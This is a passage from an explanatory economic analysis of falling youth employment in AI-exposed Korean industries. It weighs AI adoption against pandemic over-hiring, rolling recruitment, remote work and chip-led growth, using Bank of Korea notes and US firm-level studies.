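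The less exposed industries kept nearly all their youth jobs, even though there were 9% fewer young people to employ. Young people who would once have joined a software or accounting firm may now work in these industries instead. Or restaurants and shops may have enrolled more of their existing staff in the pension, which would hide losses in those industries and raise the exposed industries' share. The survey gives some support to the second explanation. Manufacturing, hotels and restaurants together accounted for 67.5% of the fall in youth employment it recorded in 2025, Asia Business Daily reported.

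In the four industries that the press named, the fall in population matches very different shares of the decline:

| Industry | Fall in youth employment | Fall beyond the 9% drop in population |
|---|---|---|
| Information services | 31.4% | 22.4 points |
| Publishing, including software | 27.4% | 18.4 points |
| Computer programming | 16.6% | 7.6 points |
| Professional services | 11.6% | 2.6 points |

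So law, accounting and consulting firms lost young workers only slightly faster than the number of young people in the country fell. In information services, the decline in the number of young people explains less than a third of the fall in youth employment.

Even these gaps may be a little too large. Graduates tend to start work in their mid-twenties, so industries that recruit them depend heavily on people aged 25 to 29. Judging by the October figures, that group shrank by nearly 3% in a year, against 1.8% for everyone aged 15 to 29. This difference could plausibly account for most of the excess in professional services, but not in publishing or information services.

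### Turning 30 and turning 50

Workers who turn 30 drop out of the youth count even if they keep their jobs. If young people had been evenly spread across the ages in 2022, about 2.3 million would have turned 30 by 2026. At an employment rate of 71%, roughly 1.6 million of those would have been in work. Employers had to replace all of them with younger people to keep the number of youth jobs level.

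An industry can lose many of its young workers without dismissing anyone, because workers turn 30 and it hires too few young people to replace them. If a firm had 80 employees under 30, ten of each age from 22 to 29, and for four years it hired nobody and nobody quit, it would end up with 40 employees under 30, a fall of 50%. If it hired 15 people in their early twenties during that time, it would have 55, a fall of 31%, which is about the same as in information services.

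The loss is smaller when people in their early thirties are included. Korea's law on youth employment counts people up to 34 as young, and Kim reports that employment in this wider group fell by 131,000 in the year to October 2026, compared with 196,000 for those under 30. Employment among people aged 30 to 34 must have risen by about 65,000. Their employment rate had already risen from 76.1% in 2020 to 80.4% in 2024, according to Mun, who also finds that Koreans are starting work later, at an average age of 23.4 for those born in 1990–1994 compared with 22.1 for those born in 1975–1979. Some of the fall in youth employment may therefore come from people starting work later rather than not at all, although most people now in their early thirties looked for their first job before generative AI existed.

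Ageing also adds to the number of workers in their 50s, whose gain of 230,000 jobs makes the youth losses look starker. But the population in its 50s is not growing fast, having risen by about 49,000 in the year to June 2022, based on figures in 이, 지 and 김. At that pace, it would have grown by 196,000 by June 2026. Even if four in five of those additional people had insured jobs, they would explain fewer than 160,000 of the 230,000. The true contribution was probably smaller, because births in Korea peaked in 1971 and the generations turning 50 since 2022 are smaller than the one before them.

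The two age groups' job changes differ by 515,000. The fall in the youth population explains about half of that gap, and including growth in the number of people in their 50s could raise the share explained to four fifths at most.

The household survey shows much weaker employment growth among people in their 50s than the Bank's count does. In the survey, their employment rose by 71,000 in the year to June 2023 but fell by 53,000 in the year to June 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Number of Employed Increases by 183,000 in June*. If many of them moved from self-employment or casual building work into insured jobs, the Bank's count would rise even if no more of them were working.

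The number of workers in their 50s in the exposed industries also grows as existing employees age. Korean internet and software companies expanded quickly around 2000, and the people they hired in their mid-twenties are now turning 50. So some of the 173,000 jobs that people in their 50s gained in these industries are probably jobs they already had.

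## Why might AI reduce jobs for the young but not for people in their 50s?

One explanation is that AI can do much of the work companies give to junior staff but mostly assists senior staff. If so, AI would lower demand for juniors relative to seniors, which economists call seniority-biased technological change. The term adapts "skill-biased technological change", the theory that computers favoured educated workers. Oh and Han concluded in 2025 that Korean employment showed this seniority pattern. The best evidence that AI can cause this pattern comes from the United States, where firms that adopted AI cut back on hiring juniors. The Bank of Korea's test results fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations.

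### How the theory works

Oh told Asia Business Daily when the 2025 note came out that most junior employees follow manuals or instructions and rely on what they learned from books. Economists call this kind of knowledge codified. Because people have written it down, AI systems can learn it from text and apply it cheaply. Senior employees depend more on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down, such as a sense of which client will reject a proposal. AI is less able to replace tacit knowledge, but it can save senior employees time by finding information and preparing drafts.

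Suppose a consulting firm's research team has six juniors and four seniors, who each work 40 hours a week. Before the firm adopts AI, the juniors spend 80 of their 240 weekly hours finding data and formatting tables, and the other 160 on analysis and first drafts.

| | Junior hours a week |
|---|---|
| Before adoption | 240 |
| AI finds the data and formats the tables | −80 |
| Juniors do their remaining work 25% faster | −32 |
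| Juniors take over some of the seniors' simpler work | +32 |
| After adoption | 160 |

The team now needs four juniors, and it still needs four seniors if they use the time they save to check the AI's output. The manager doesn't have to dismiss anyone, because two juniors will probably leave or be promoted within a year or two, and the firm can choose not to replace them.

This assumes the team does the same amount of work as before. If lower costs brought in 50% more projects, the team would need six juniors again, but also six seniors.

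Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use a model with the same three changes:

change in demand for juniors = −displacement + productivity effect + reallocation

They rank tasks by complexity. Juniors do every task below a certain level and seniors do the rest. Displacement happens when AI takes over the simplest tasks, like the data and tables in the example. The productivity effect is the change in the hours juniors need for their remaining tasks, which can rise or fall. Reallocation raises demand for juniors, because AI helps them do some tasks that used to need a senior.

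The model does not predict that AI will increase the number of senior jobs. If a firm's output stays the same, its seniors lose a few tasks to juniors and usually need less time for the others. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that any growth in senior employment could come from changes outside the model, such as firms expanding. So their theory can explain why Korea's exposed industries did not lose workers in their 50s, but it does not by itself explain why they gained 173,000.

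Age is also a rough guide to seniority. The Bank's figures put a 55-year-old who has just started as a hospital cleaner in the same group as a software architect with 30 years' experience. The gain among people in their 50s therefore doesn't show that employers wanted more tacit knowledge, although 홍 reports that another team at the Bank found rising demand for expertise and experience.

### American firms that adopted AI

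Oh and Han cite Hosseini and Lichtinger's study as evidence that AI replaces entry-level workers. Its latest version, from May 2026, uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million people who worked at 281,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, gives each job one of seven seniority levels based on the job itself and the person's work history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two levels as junior.

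They count a firm as having adopted AI if it posted at least one job advert for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. To find these adverts, they searched almost 200 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out the integrator jobs from the 603,000 matches. The 10,433 adopters make up only 3.7% of the firms but have about 16% of the employees. The comparison group is the other 270,678 firms.

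A firm's adoption of AI is a more direct measure than an occupation's exposure score. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also finds a gap for young Americans and none for experienced ones, but it compares occupations by exposure.

Hosseini and Lichtinger then compare how employment changed in the two groups of firms:

effect of adoption = change at adopting firms − change at other firms

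Junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with the other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

However, adopters are larger than the other firms, with an average of 546 employees compared with 108, and more than half of them are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of the others. Many technology companies cut back in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and adjust for anything that affected juniors across a whole sector. The gap is still about 9%. As the theory predicts, junior employment at adopting firms also fell by about 7% in highly exposed occupations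 relative to less exposed ones, with no such fall among seniors.

The timing is harder to explain. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, before most of the adopters had posted their first integrator advert. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, though they can't test this with their data. But when they measure time from each firm's first advert, they find no decline in the two years before it and an 8% decline in the two years after. If firms had cut hiring well in advance, some of the decline should appear before the advert.

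Adopters reduced junior employment by hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing them. Compared with other firms, they hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter from 2023 onwards, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, but this is relative to 5.06 junior hires a quarter, which appears to be the average for all firms in the sample. Adopters hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25% of their normal junior hiring. Some of the drop may also reflect adopters' larger size. The estimate is in numbers of people, so adopters would show the largest drop even if every firm cut hiring by the same percentage.

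In Korea, more young people have been leaving jobs in AI-exposed industries, the opposite of what happened at the American firms that adopted AI. Either Korean employers have responded to AI differently, or the extra departures have another cause.

The 9% fall at adopters amounts to a little over 1% of all junior jobs in the sample, because adopters employ only about 13% of the juniors. The true effect on the whole job market could be larger, because many firms use AI without advertising for an integrator, or smaller, if other firms hired some of the juniors whom adopters turned away.

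Employers can also keep a junior job and change what it involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores the tasks in job adverts and finds that advertised work has become less exposed to AI. Since the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline in exposure has come from employers advertising different kinds of jobs, and 39% from new tasks within the same occupation, industry and seniority level. The study concludes that AI is doing more than shifting demand between junior and senior workers.

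### What the Bank of Korea tested

Oh and Han did not observe which Korean firms had adopted AI, so they compared industries by their AI scores.

If the theory is right, young people should lose fewer jobs where complementarity is high and AI mostly assists workers. Oh described these jobs as ones that need judgement or where AI errors would be serious. The results fit the theory. Among exposed industries, youth employment fell by an average of 9% where complementarity was high and 15% where it was low. The number of young people in Korea fell by about 7% over those three years, so the losses beyond population decline were about 2% and 8%.

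That is a large difference, but Oh and Han report no significance test for it in their summary of the note, and the industries differ in other ways. Health care and air transport did not lose young workers, but an ageing population needs more nurses regardless of AI, and airlines were still recovering from the pandemic in July 2022. A stronger test would compare industries with similar growth in demand, or check whether youth employment in these industries followed the same trend before 2022.

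The Bank of Korea found no clear effect on wages. It attributes this to wage stickiness, meaning that employers rarely cut pay in the short term and instead adjust the number of workers first. According to Oh, pay rises for the young people who did find jobs may also have hidden some downward pressure on wages, and a wage gap is likely to appear if the trend continues.

The wage result is weak evidence about whether AI is responsible, because it has other possible explanations. Youth wages should fall if employers want fewer young workers and rise if fewer young people are available, so they may barely move when both happen at once. Average pay can also rise because firms hire only the strongest applicants, even if they offer each applicant less than before.

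In the August 2026 result, youth employment fell more where AI mainly automates work than where it assists people. This result depends on how people use AI as well as the kind of work they do. Asia Business Daily and Xinhua do not report how the team measured automation or whether it tested the difference statistically.

Hosseini and Lichtinger measure automation with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the AI model Claude by task and by type of use. They count a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, and as augmentation if the user is learning, checking work or developing an idea. In occupations with mostly junior workers, more than half of the conversations are automation, compared with 40% in occupations with mostly senior workers. This supports the theory's claim that junior work is easier to hand over.

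But a measure like this doesn't show whether anyone lost a job. A programmer who asks Claude to write a function has automated a task and may move on to the next one. The comparison also doesn't show that firms could save junior jobs by using AI differently. Oh said the effect on employment depends on how firms use AI, not just on whether they adopt it, but how they use it depends partly on the work they do. A company that processes standard forms has more to automate than a hospital does.

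### Does helping beginners raise or lower demand for them?

The June 2026 productivity note by Oh's team seems to complicate the theory. Workers saved an average of 3.8% of their working time with AI, and less experienced workers saved more. 서 and colleagues used a survey of 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64, which the Bank carried out in May and June 2025. The longer-serving half of the sample saved 1.3 percentage points less than the others, a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

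The "low-skilled" workers who benefited most in the note are those who had spent less time with their employer, whatever their education. University graduates saved 1.0 point more than people who had only finished secondary school. People aged 15 to 29 saved 1.6 points more than those aged 50 to 64, though this is significant only at the 10% level. AI therefore seems to save the most time for graduates who are new to their jobs, the same group that has had trouble finding work.

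Studies of individual tasks give a similar result. In one that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, AI assistance raised customer-support workers' productivity by about 14%, and beginners gained the most.

Employers might hire more beginners if AI supplies some of the experience beginners lack, because they would then be better value relative to seniors and could take on harder work earlier. Lower costs can also bring in more customers, and firms need more staff as they grow.

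Employers might also hire fewer juniors. If a team has a fixed number of reports to write and AI helps each junior write them faster, it needs fewer juniors. Studies of individual tasks can't detect this because the researchers assign the work, whereas a firm can give the whole task to AI.

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the answer for the tasks that juniors keep depends on how easily a firm can replace the output of one task with more of another. They call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a firm's total output stays the same:

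junior hours after ÷ junior hours before = (new unit cost ÷ old unit cost)^σ × (1 + productivity gain)^(σ − 1)

The table uses hypothetical figures: AI makes juniors 25% more productive and lowers the firm's unit cost by 10%.

| σ | Change in junior hours on the tasks they keep |
|---|---|
| 0 (the firm needs tasks in fixed proportions) | −20% |
| 0.5 | −15% |
| 1 | −10% |
| 2 | +1% |
| 3 | +14% |

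The research team in the earlier example has a σ of 0, because every report needs both data and analysis. A marketing firm that can replace expensive television campaigns with many online adverts would have a higher σ, and might give its juniors more hours on the tasks they keep. But it could still need fewer juniors overall, because AI has taken over their simplest tasks.

The American evidence so far points to lower demand for beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched the job adverts of 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI dropped AI-exposed tasks from their junior adverts more than other firms did, but not from their senior ones. The difference for juniors is only marginally significant in most of their estimates. They found no sign that senior tasks had moved into junior jobs, which would have raised demand for beginners.

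No comparable test exists for Korea, but a rough calculation shows that even small time savings could noticeably reduce youth employment. About half of Korean workers use generative AI for work, so a 3.8% saving among users is about 2% of all working time. If employers cut staff by 2% entirely through hiring fewer young people, who probably make up 15% to 20% of insured workers, youth employment would fall by 10% to 13%. By comparison, the exposed industries lost about 7% of their youth jobs beyond what population decline explains.

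This would happen even if AI saved as much time for people in their 50s as for beginners, because older workers already have jobs. Replacing staff is expensive in Korea, partly because of legal job protection. The head of the Bank's employment trends team told 홍 that too much protection puts the burden on young people. Seniority bias in the technology may therefore be only part of the reason young people lose out.

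The calculation is an upper limit, though, because employers can cut staff only if they benefit from the time workers save. 서 and colleagues found no correlation between the time people saved and the extra work they completed. Some workers may take the time as a break, or wait for a manager to approve what they finished early. Since most Korean firms have not built AI into how they organise work, many employers may not have noticed the saving.

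### Why the effect might fade

Oh expects young people to adapt to AI faster than older workers, which could make them more attractive to employers. His team's survey gives this some support. For each percentage point of working time saved, people aged 15 to 39 increased their output by about 0.6 points more than people aged 50 to 64 did. But this difference is significant only at the 10% level and relies on workers' own estimates of their output.

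Employers may also have overreacted. Hosseini and Lichtinger write that the decline in junior hiring at American firms could prove temporary if firms stopped hiring because they overestimated how soon AI would replace juniors. The Korean survey dates from mid-2025, and AI has improved considerably since then. If AI becomes able to do more of the work that now depends on experience, seniors could lose jobs too, which could also narrow the gap between them and juniors.

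Oh also argues that firms need to train their future senior staff. 서 and colleagues point out that juniors have learned by doing routine work, such as tidying data and writing standard reports, and gradually taking on harder tasks. Routine work also helps pay for training, because beginners produce something useful while they learn. Once AI does that work more cheaply, training a junior costs the firm more.

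A single firm has less incentive to train future senior staff than the economy as a whole does. A company that trains a junior for five years may lose them to a competitor that trained nobody, so each company would prefer that others do the training. According to 홍, the Bank's researchers find that Korean firms already prefer experienced recruits and have less reason to hire and train new ones. Large companies that keep staff for decades have the most to gain from training their own.

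In the year to June 2026, AI-exposed industries lost youth jobs almost as fast as before.

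## What besides AI could explain the pattern?

Pandemic over-hiring is the strongest alternative explanation to AI, because it would also lead to job losses among young people in many of the same industries. If the highly exposed industries employed about 8% more young people in June 2022 than they needed, a return to normal staffing and the shrinking youth population could together explain all 268,000 lost jobs. The Bank of Korea also lists employers' preference for experienced recruits, remote work, growth led by chip-making and the cost of replacing workers as possible causes. It has not reported a test that separates these causes from AI.

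### Over-hiring and the June 2022 baseline

During the pandemic, people shopped, studied and worked online, and digital companies hired because they expected demand and investment to keep growing. According to 홍, the Bank's August note describes the labour market in these industries as overheated and suggests that some of the later job losses may be a return to normal.

A correction like this would hit young people hardest even if employers had no preference for older workers. Companies that expand quickly take on many recent graduates. When they stop expanding, their young staff turn 30 and no new graduates replace them. Higher interest rates probably made the correction sharper. The Bank of Korea raised its policy rate from 0.5% in mid-2021 to 3.5% in January 2023, which made it harder for loss-making start-ups to raise money.

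June 2022 came near the end of the boom, so counting from that month makes the fall look large. Counting from an earlier year gives:

change since the earlier year = (1 + growth up to June 2022) × (1 − fall since June 2022) − 1

Hong reports how far youth employment has fallen in four industries since June 2022, but not how fast it grew before then, so the table uses three hypothetical growth rates for 2019 to 2022.

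| Industry | Fall since June 2022 | Change since 2019 if youth jobs first grew 10% | If they grew 20% | If they grew 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information services | −31.4% | −25% | −18% | −11% |
| Publishing, including software | −27.4% | −20% | −13% | −6% |
| Computer programming | −16.6% | −8% | 0% | +8% |
| Professional services | −11.6% | −3% | +6% | +15% |

If the hiring boom increased the young workforce at programming firms by 20%, these firms would now have as many young employees as in 2019, so over-hiring could plausibly explain the whole fall. In information services, the boom would have had to increase the young workforce by 46% to explain the whole fall.

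Across the exposed industries as a whole, much less over-hiring would be enough to explain the losses. On the rough estimate used earlier, they had 1.7 million youth jobs in June 2022 and 1.43 million four years later. The 9% fall in the youth population would by itself have reduced 1.57 million jobs to 1.43 million. The exposed industries would therefore have needed to start about 130,000 jobs, or about 8%, above their normal level. The excess would be 3% if they had 2.3 million youth jobs in June 2022 and 13% if they had 1.4 million.

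An excess of 8% is believable, since the youth employment rate for the whole economy rose by nearly that proportion in the year to May 2022 alone. But much of that rise probably came from restaurants and shops reopening. These are mostly in the less exposed group of industries, which has since kept nearly all its youth jobs. The exposed group also includes schools and banks, which had less reason to over-hire than game studios did.

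The change in the youth employment rate also depends on the starting year. The annual rate peaked at 46.6% in 2022. It averaged 43.7% in the first nine months of 2026, according to 金融界's *韩国央行报告称青年就业率43.7%，低于2022年，就业质量指数均值下滑* (2026). But 송 reports that youth employment rates still look better than in the 2010s, so a comparison with the years before the pandemic would not show a decline.

A peak in 2022 can't inflate two of the August results, because the Bank compared young people's share of new hires and their departures from exposed industries with figures from before the pandemic. The rise in departures may still be part of a correction, since firms that took on too many young people would later lose or dismiss more of them. The rise fits over-hiring better than it fits the American evidence on AI, where fewer juniors left the firms that adopted it.

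The recent losses are harder to explain by over-hiring. A correction should fade as staff numbers return to normal, but losses in the exposed industries hardly slowed in the latest year, and those in computer programming sped up. Few firms would still be reversing their 2021 hiring five years later, though a company that stopped recruiting then would keep losing young workers from the count as they turned 30.

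### The preference for experienced recruits

Large Korean companies traditionally recruited graduates in batches on a fixed schedule and trained them after they joined. Many now advertise each vacancy as it arises, a practice Koreans call rolling recruitment. A manager filling one post usually wants somebody who can do the job immediately, which puts inexperienced applicants at a disadvantage. Financial News' *Instead of Open Recruitment, Frequent Hiring* (2025) links this change to a drop of 47,000 in the number of large-company employees in their 20s.

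A January 2026 Bank of Korea report also links longer job searches to slow economic growth, rolling recruitment and employers' preference for experience, according to The Korea Times' *Young Koreans face double strain from longer job searches, rising housing costs* (2026). In the statistics office's 2026 survey, one in five young people who had not found work since graduating had been without a job for more than three years, the highest share on record, Financial News reported that July.

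The Bank had tried to measure the effect of experienced hiring in February 2025, with a search-and-matching model. Models of this type start from the fact that job-seekers and vacancies take time to find each other. In the simplest version, if f is the chance that someone without a job finds one in a given month, and s is the chance that someone with a job leaves it:

share of time in work = f ÷ (f + s)

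When firms reserve some vacancies for experienced people, beginners take longer to find a first job. They therefore also take longer to gain the experience they need to qualify for the reserved vacancies.

According to the Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*, the share of people with a regular job (an employee job that is neither temporary nor daily) was 17 percentage points lower among people in their 20s than among those in their 30s. When the Bank's economists removed experienced hiring from the model, the gap shrank to 10 points, so they attributed the other 7 points, or about 40% of the gap, to experienced hiring.

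The model also follows a young person through 30 years in the labour market. Experienced hiring cuts their expected time in work from 21.7 years to 19.7. In the simple formula above, f would have to fall by 27% to produce that drop if s stayed the same. The present value of the young person's lifetime income falls by 13.4%, from about 390 million won to 340 million.

The economists then assumed that people without experience get discouraged and put 30% less effort into looking for work. In this scenario, the employment rate for people in their 20s falls by another 5.4 points, but the gap with people in their 30s widens by only 1.1 points. So the rate for people in their 30s also falls by over 4 points, presumably because many reach that age without having had a proper first job.

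The 40% is a share of the gap between two age groups at one time, not of the youth jobs lost since 2022, and it doesn't show which industries lost those jobs. The model also doesn't show why firms came to prefer experienced people. If AI is one of the reasons, the 40% already includes part of AI's effect.

Employers' preference for experienced workers also predates the job losses. According to 홍, the Bank's October note dates the shift to before the pandemic, when regular jobs were already becoming more specialised. But the youth employment rate rose until 2022, so a gradual shift can't explain the later fall unless something sped it up. The note says the preference has grown stronger in occupations and industries exposed to AI. Oh agrees that AI accelerated the shift, and told Asia Business Daily that companies' own training programmes had also weakened. On this view, AI reduces youth employment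 partly by strengthening the preference for experience, so the two are not really competing explanations.

A preference for hiring experienced workers should mainly benefit people with five or ten years of work behind them. Employment among people aged 30 to 34 did rise by about 65,000 in the year to October 2026, while the number of people in their twenties fell. This preference doesn't explain as well why people in their 50s gained 173,000 jobs in AI-exposed industries, because companies seeking experienced recruits rarely need someone with 30 years of experience.

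### Remote work

New employees learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, because they can overhear how those colleagues handle difficult clients and ask small questions without arranging a call. According to 홍, the August note argues that remote work reduced this feedback and made juniors slower to learn. Senior staff already had the skills and could work well from home, so their productivity rose relative to that of juniors. That would give employers less reason to hire beginners.

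Jobs that people can do from home are mostly office jobs, and so are many of the jobs most exposed to AI. If remote work had caused the losses, we would therefore also expect young people to lose jobs in software, publishing and professional services. The overlap also weakens Oh and Han's finding that young people lost fewer jobs in exposed industries where AI mainly assists workers. Health care, education and air transport, which lost no young workers, are also industries where most staff have to work in person, and employers there did not hire for a digital boom. Oh and Han would therefore have found the same difference if remote work or over-hiring had caused the losses.

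Timing is a weakness of the remote-work explanation. Remote work spread in 2020 and should have started to damage juniors' prospects then, but youth employment grew strongly in 2021 and early 2022. The hiring boom may have hidden the damage, or employers may have needed a year or two to notice that juniors were learning slowly. Many companies have also called their staff back to the office since then, so the effect should be getting weaker. 홍 and Asia Business Daily report the Bank's argument about remote work but give no estimate of how many jobs it eliminated.

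### Chip-led growth and the cost of replacing workers

The Bank's employment trends team offered a broader diagnosis in its issue note of 26 October 2026, 청년고용 부진 및 정책 과제 ("Weak youth employment and policy tasks"). *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) explains that the team calls regular jobs the primary labour market and temporary and daily jobs the secondary one. The team finds that young people have increasingly entered the secondary market since 2023.

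The smaller youth population accounts for some of the 15 to 20% drop in young people entering regular jobs. The measures of job quality are more telling because they describe young people who do have work:

- One in three works in a temporary or daily job, according to 이데일리's *“대기업 기다리던 건 옛말”…눈 낮춘 청년 3명 중 1명 임시직* (2026).
- Part-time work is becoming more common among young employees, and more of them work part-time because they can't find full-time work, 홍 reports. University graduates account for much of the rise in temporary, daily and part-time jobs.
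- An index of the quality of young people's jobs averaged 101.1 in 2014–2019 and 94.7 from 2023 to September 2026. These values come from 金融界, in an item that carries a notice that AI wrote it, but 서울신문 also reports that the index fell.

The share of people aged 30 to 59 who hold regular jobs has risen over the same period. The pay gap between regular and non-regular workers has also widened since the pandemic, so young people who settle for a temporary job now give up more pay.

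Young people who wait for a better job often don't get one. The October note cites a panel survey in which 88% of young people who wanted to work for a large company had not entered the primary labor market a year later. Many of them were unemployed or had stopped looking. Fewer young people now aim for large companies or public bodies, according to 서울신문.

The team's first explanation is that the industries driving growth hire few people. Chip-makers and other IT manufacturers produce a growing share of Korea's output and exports from expensive, highly automated plants, while services and other kinds of manufacturing still do most of the hiring for regular jobs. The economy can therefore grow quickly without creating many regular jobs.

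The chip boom has done little to help young workers, according to employment insurance data from September 2026. The number of insured workers in the chip industry had risen by 7% in a year, but the number aged 29 and under across the economy had fallen by 55,000, according to 이 (2026), in *AI 시대 반도체 고용 7% 뛰었는데…청년 일자리는 5.5만명 줄었다*. Manufacturing accounted for 21,000 of that fall.

Chip-led growth explains weak hiring in general better than it explains why 94% of the youth job losses were in AI-exposed industries. It does not directly explain why young people would lose jobs in publishing or information services. The slump outside the chip industry has been worst in sectors that generally score low for AI exposure. Asia Economy reported that in January 2026 employment was down 23,000 in manufacturing and 20,000 in construction from a year earlier, and that both had been shrinking for more than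 a year. Yet the Bank counted only 17,000 youth jobs lost in the less exposed industries over four years. The slump could still reduce youth employment in exposed industries indirectly, because struggling steelmakers and builders buy less software, advertising and legal advice.

The team's second explanation is the cost of replacing workers, which includes recruitment, training and the legal protection of existing staff. Jun reports that Korea ranks 10th of 23 major economies, only slightly above the middle, for how strictly it protects regular workers against individual dismissal. The Bank adds that countries with stronger protection generally have lower youth employment rates, but those countries also differ from the rest in many other ways.

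Replacement costs affect which workers lose out when something else reduces demand for labour, but they can't have started the decline, because Korea did not suddenly make dismissal harder in 2022. A company that finds it expensive to dismiss a 52-year-old will cut recruitment instead, whether the cause is AI, poor sales or too much hiring in 2021. The contrast between young workers and people in their 50s is therefore weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because any shock to Korean employers would probably produce a similar contrast.

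Some of young Koreans' difficulties predate generative AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says young Koreans are more likely to have a degree than their peers in any other member country, but relatively few of them have jobs, even as small firms struggle to find workers. This mismatch may explain why graduates are so vulnerable when the limited number of professional jobs they compete for shrinks.

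### How to tell the causes apart

Comparing industries by their exposure scores can't show what caused the job losses, because software firms are exposed to AI, over-hired in the pandemic and let people work from home. But the timing of the losses and the firms where they occur should differ depending on the cause.

| Cause | Exposed industries before November 2022 | Firms in the same industry that don't use AI | Losses in 2025 and 2026 |
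|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No unusual fall in youth jobs | Lose few young workers | Grow as more firms adopt AI |
| Over-hiring | Youth jobs rise well above their earlier trend | Lose as many as AI users that expanded equally fast | Fade |
| Experienced hiring | Young people's share of hires already falling | Also hire fewer beginners | Continue at a similar pace |
| Remote work | Losses begin in 2020 or soon after | Lose young workers if staff work from home | Fade as staff return to the office |

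The first test is to track youth employment in exposed and less exposed industries for several years before ChatGPT's release. For each month, economists would calculate:

gap = change in youth jobs in exposed industries (%) − change in youth jobs in other industries (%)

If the gap was stable until late 2022 and then fell steadily, something new must have happened to the exposed industries. If it rose sharply from 2020 to 2022 and has only returned to its 2019 level, over-hiring is enough to explain the decline. If it was already falling in 2018, that would suggest a long-term change, such as a shift toward hiring experienced workers.

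The Bank partly checks for earlier trends by comparing hires and departures with earlier years, but these comparisons don't show the trend from one year to the next. Oh and Han summarise their 2025 results by exposure, complementarity and wages, and don't mention a check on earlier trends.

A second and stronger test would compare firms that adopted AI with firms in the same industry that did not. Over-hiring and remote work affected both, so a larger fall in junior jobs at the adopters would be much harder to explain without AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger made this comparison for the United States. The Bank's closest result compares industries where AI mainly automates work with industries where it mainly assists people, so it has the same weakness as the Bank's other industry comparisons.

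The data for a Korean version probably exist. Economists could link the pension records to government surveys of businesses' AI use and track the ages of each firm's employees before and after adoption. They would also need each firm's growth rate between 2019 and 2022. A company that hired hundreds of programmers in 2021 is more likely both to adopt AI and to have too many programmers, so even with this comparison, economists could mistake a correction of past overhiring for an effect of AI.

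The Bank's survey of AI use covers workers, so it can't show whether their employers have stopped hiring. 서 and colleagues, who analysed the survey, note that productivity across the whole economy has not clearly improved yet. That is weak evidence against AI as a cause, because the exposed industries' unexplained loss of about 115,000 youth jobs is only 0.7% of the 16 million people in the pension records, too small to have much effect on national productivity. Productivity within software or publishing would be better evidence. If AI replaced the young staff, those firms should produce as much as before with fewer people, whereas if they were cutting back after a boom, their sales should be weaker.

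The third test is whether the losses grew as AI use did. By mid-2025, 63.5% of Korean workers had used AI, and Oh and Han estimate that it was spreading eight times as fast as the internet did in its early years.

The exposed industries started with 1.7 million youth jobs. Based on a rough calculation from the Bank's two notes, the decline in population alone would have eliminated about 119,000 of them by July 2025 and 153,000 by June 2026.

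| Exposed industries | July 2022 to July 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Youth jobs lost | 208,000 | 60,000 |
| Loss expected from population | 119,000 | 34,000 |
| Remaining loss | 89,000 | 26,000 |
| Remaining loss per month | 2,500 | 2,400 |

The remaining loss hardly changed from one period to the next, although AI use grew enormously. That doesn't fit AI as the only cause, or over-hiring as the only cause, since a correction should have faded by 2025. It would fit a mixture in which over-hiring caused most of the early losses and AI most of the recent ones, or a steady move towards hiring experienced workers. Three-year averages can hide changes of pace within each period, and revisions to the pension data could easily move the 26,000 figure by several thousand. Monthly figures for each industry, compared with the dates when its firms began using AI, would be far more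 informative than these two averages.

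## Do other Korean studies agree?

Other Korean studies mostly agree that young people have fared worse in work exposed to AI, but they disagree about which jobs were lost and when. The largest disagreement is over software and professional firms, where the Bank of Korea's figures show youth employment falling from 2022, while the household survey shows it growing until recently. Regression studies find no clear effect of generative AI on Korean employment, but their data end in 2023.

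### More exposed jobs, but fewer for people in their 20s

Four weeks after the August note, the Bank's regional economists published a result that appears to contradict it. 홍 reported that employment in occupations highly exposed to generative AI had risen by 247,000 in three years. The headline attributed the new jobs to AI.

Regional team leader Jeong Min-su and three colleagues scored occupations for three kinds of AI, according to Hankyoreh's *韓国、ＡＩ普及で首都圏への雇用集中がさらに深刻化* (2026). Generative AI produces text and images, agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks, and physical AI controls robots and other machines.

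The two notes are compatible because the gain of 247,000 jobs covers workers of all ages. The number of people in their 20s in these occupations fell, so older workers must have gained more than that. Oh's team found the same contrast between age groups in exposed industries.

Jeong's team counts jobs by occupation, which avoids one weakness of the 94% figure. But Hong doesn't report how many jobs people in their 20s lost, or whether they lost a larger proportion in exposed occupations than in others. The number of people in their 20s falls each year, so we would expect them to hold somewhat fewer jobs in almost every occupation.

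The headline about AI creating jobs has the same flaw as the headlines about AI destroying them. 백 and Lee found that exposed industries already tended to have higher employment between 2019 and 2022, so these occupations might have grown even without AI.

The regional figures allow a rough test of AI's role. The share of firms using AI is 2.5 times as high in Seoul as in large provincial cities. The capital region, which has about half of Korea's population, gained 80.8% of the new AI-exposed jobs. If firms that adopt AI stop hiring juniors, people in their 20s should have lost more of these jobs around Seoul than elsewhere, yet 홍 reports almost no difference. This is only weak evidence against AI as the cause, because young Koreans move to Seoul for work. If the young population fell more slowly there, an equal fall in jobs would mean a young person's chance of having one fell more there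 than elsewhere.

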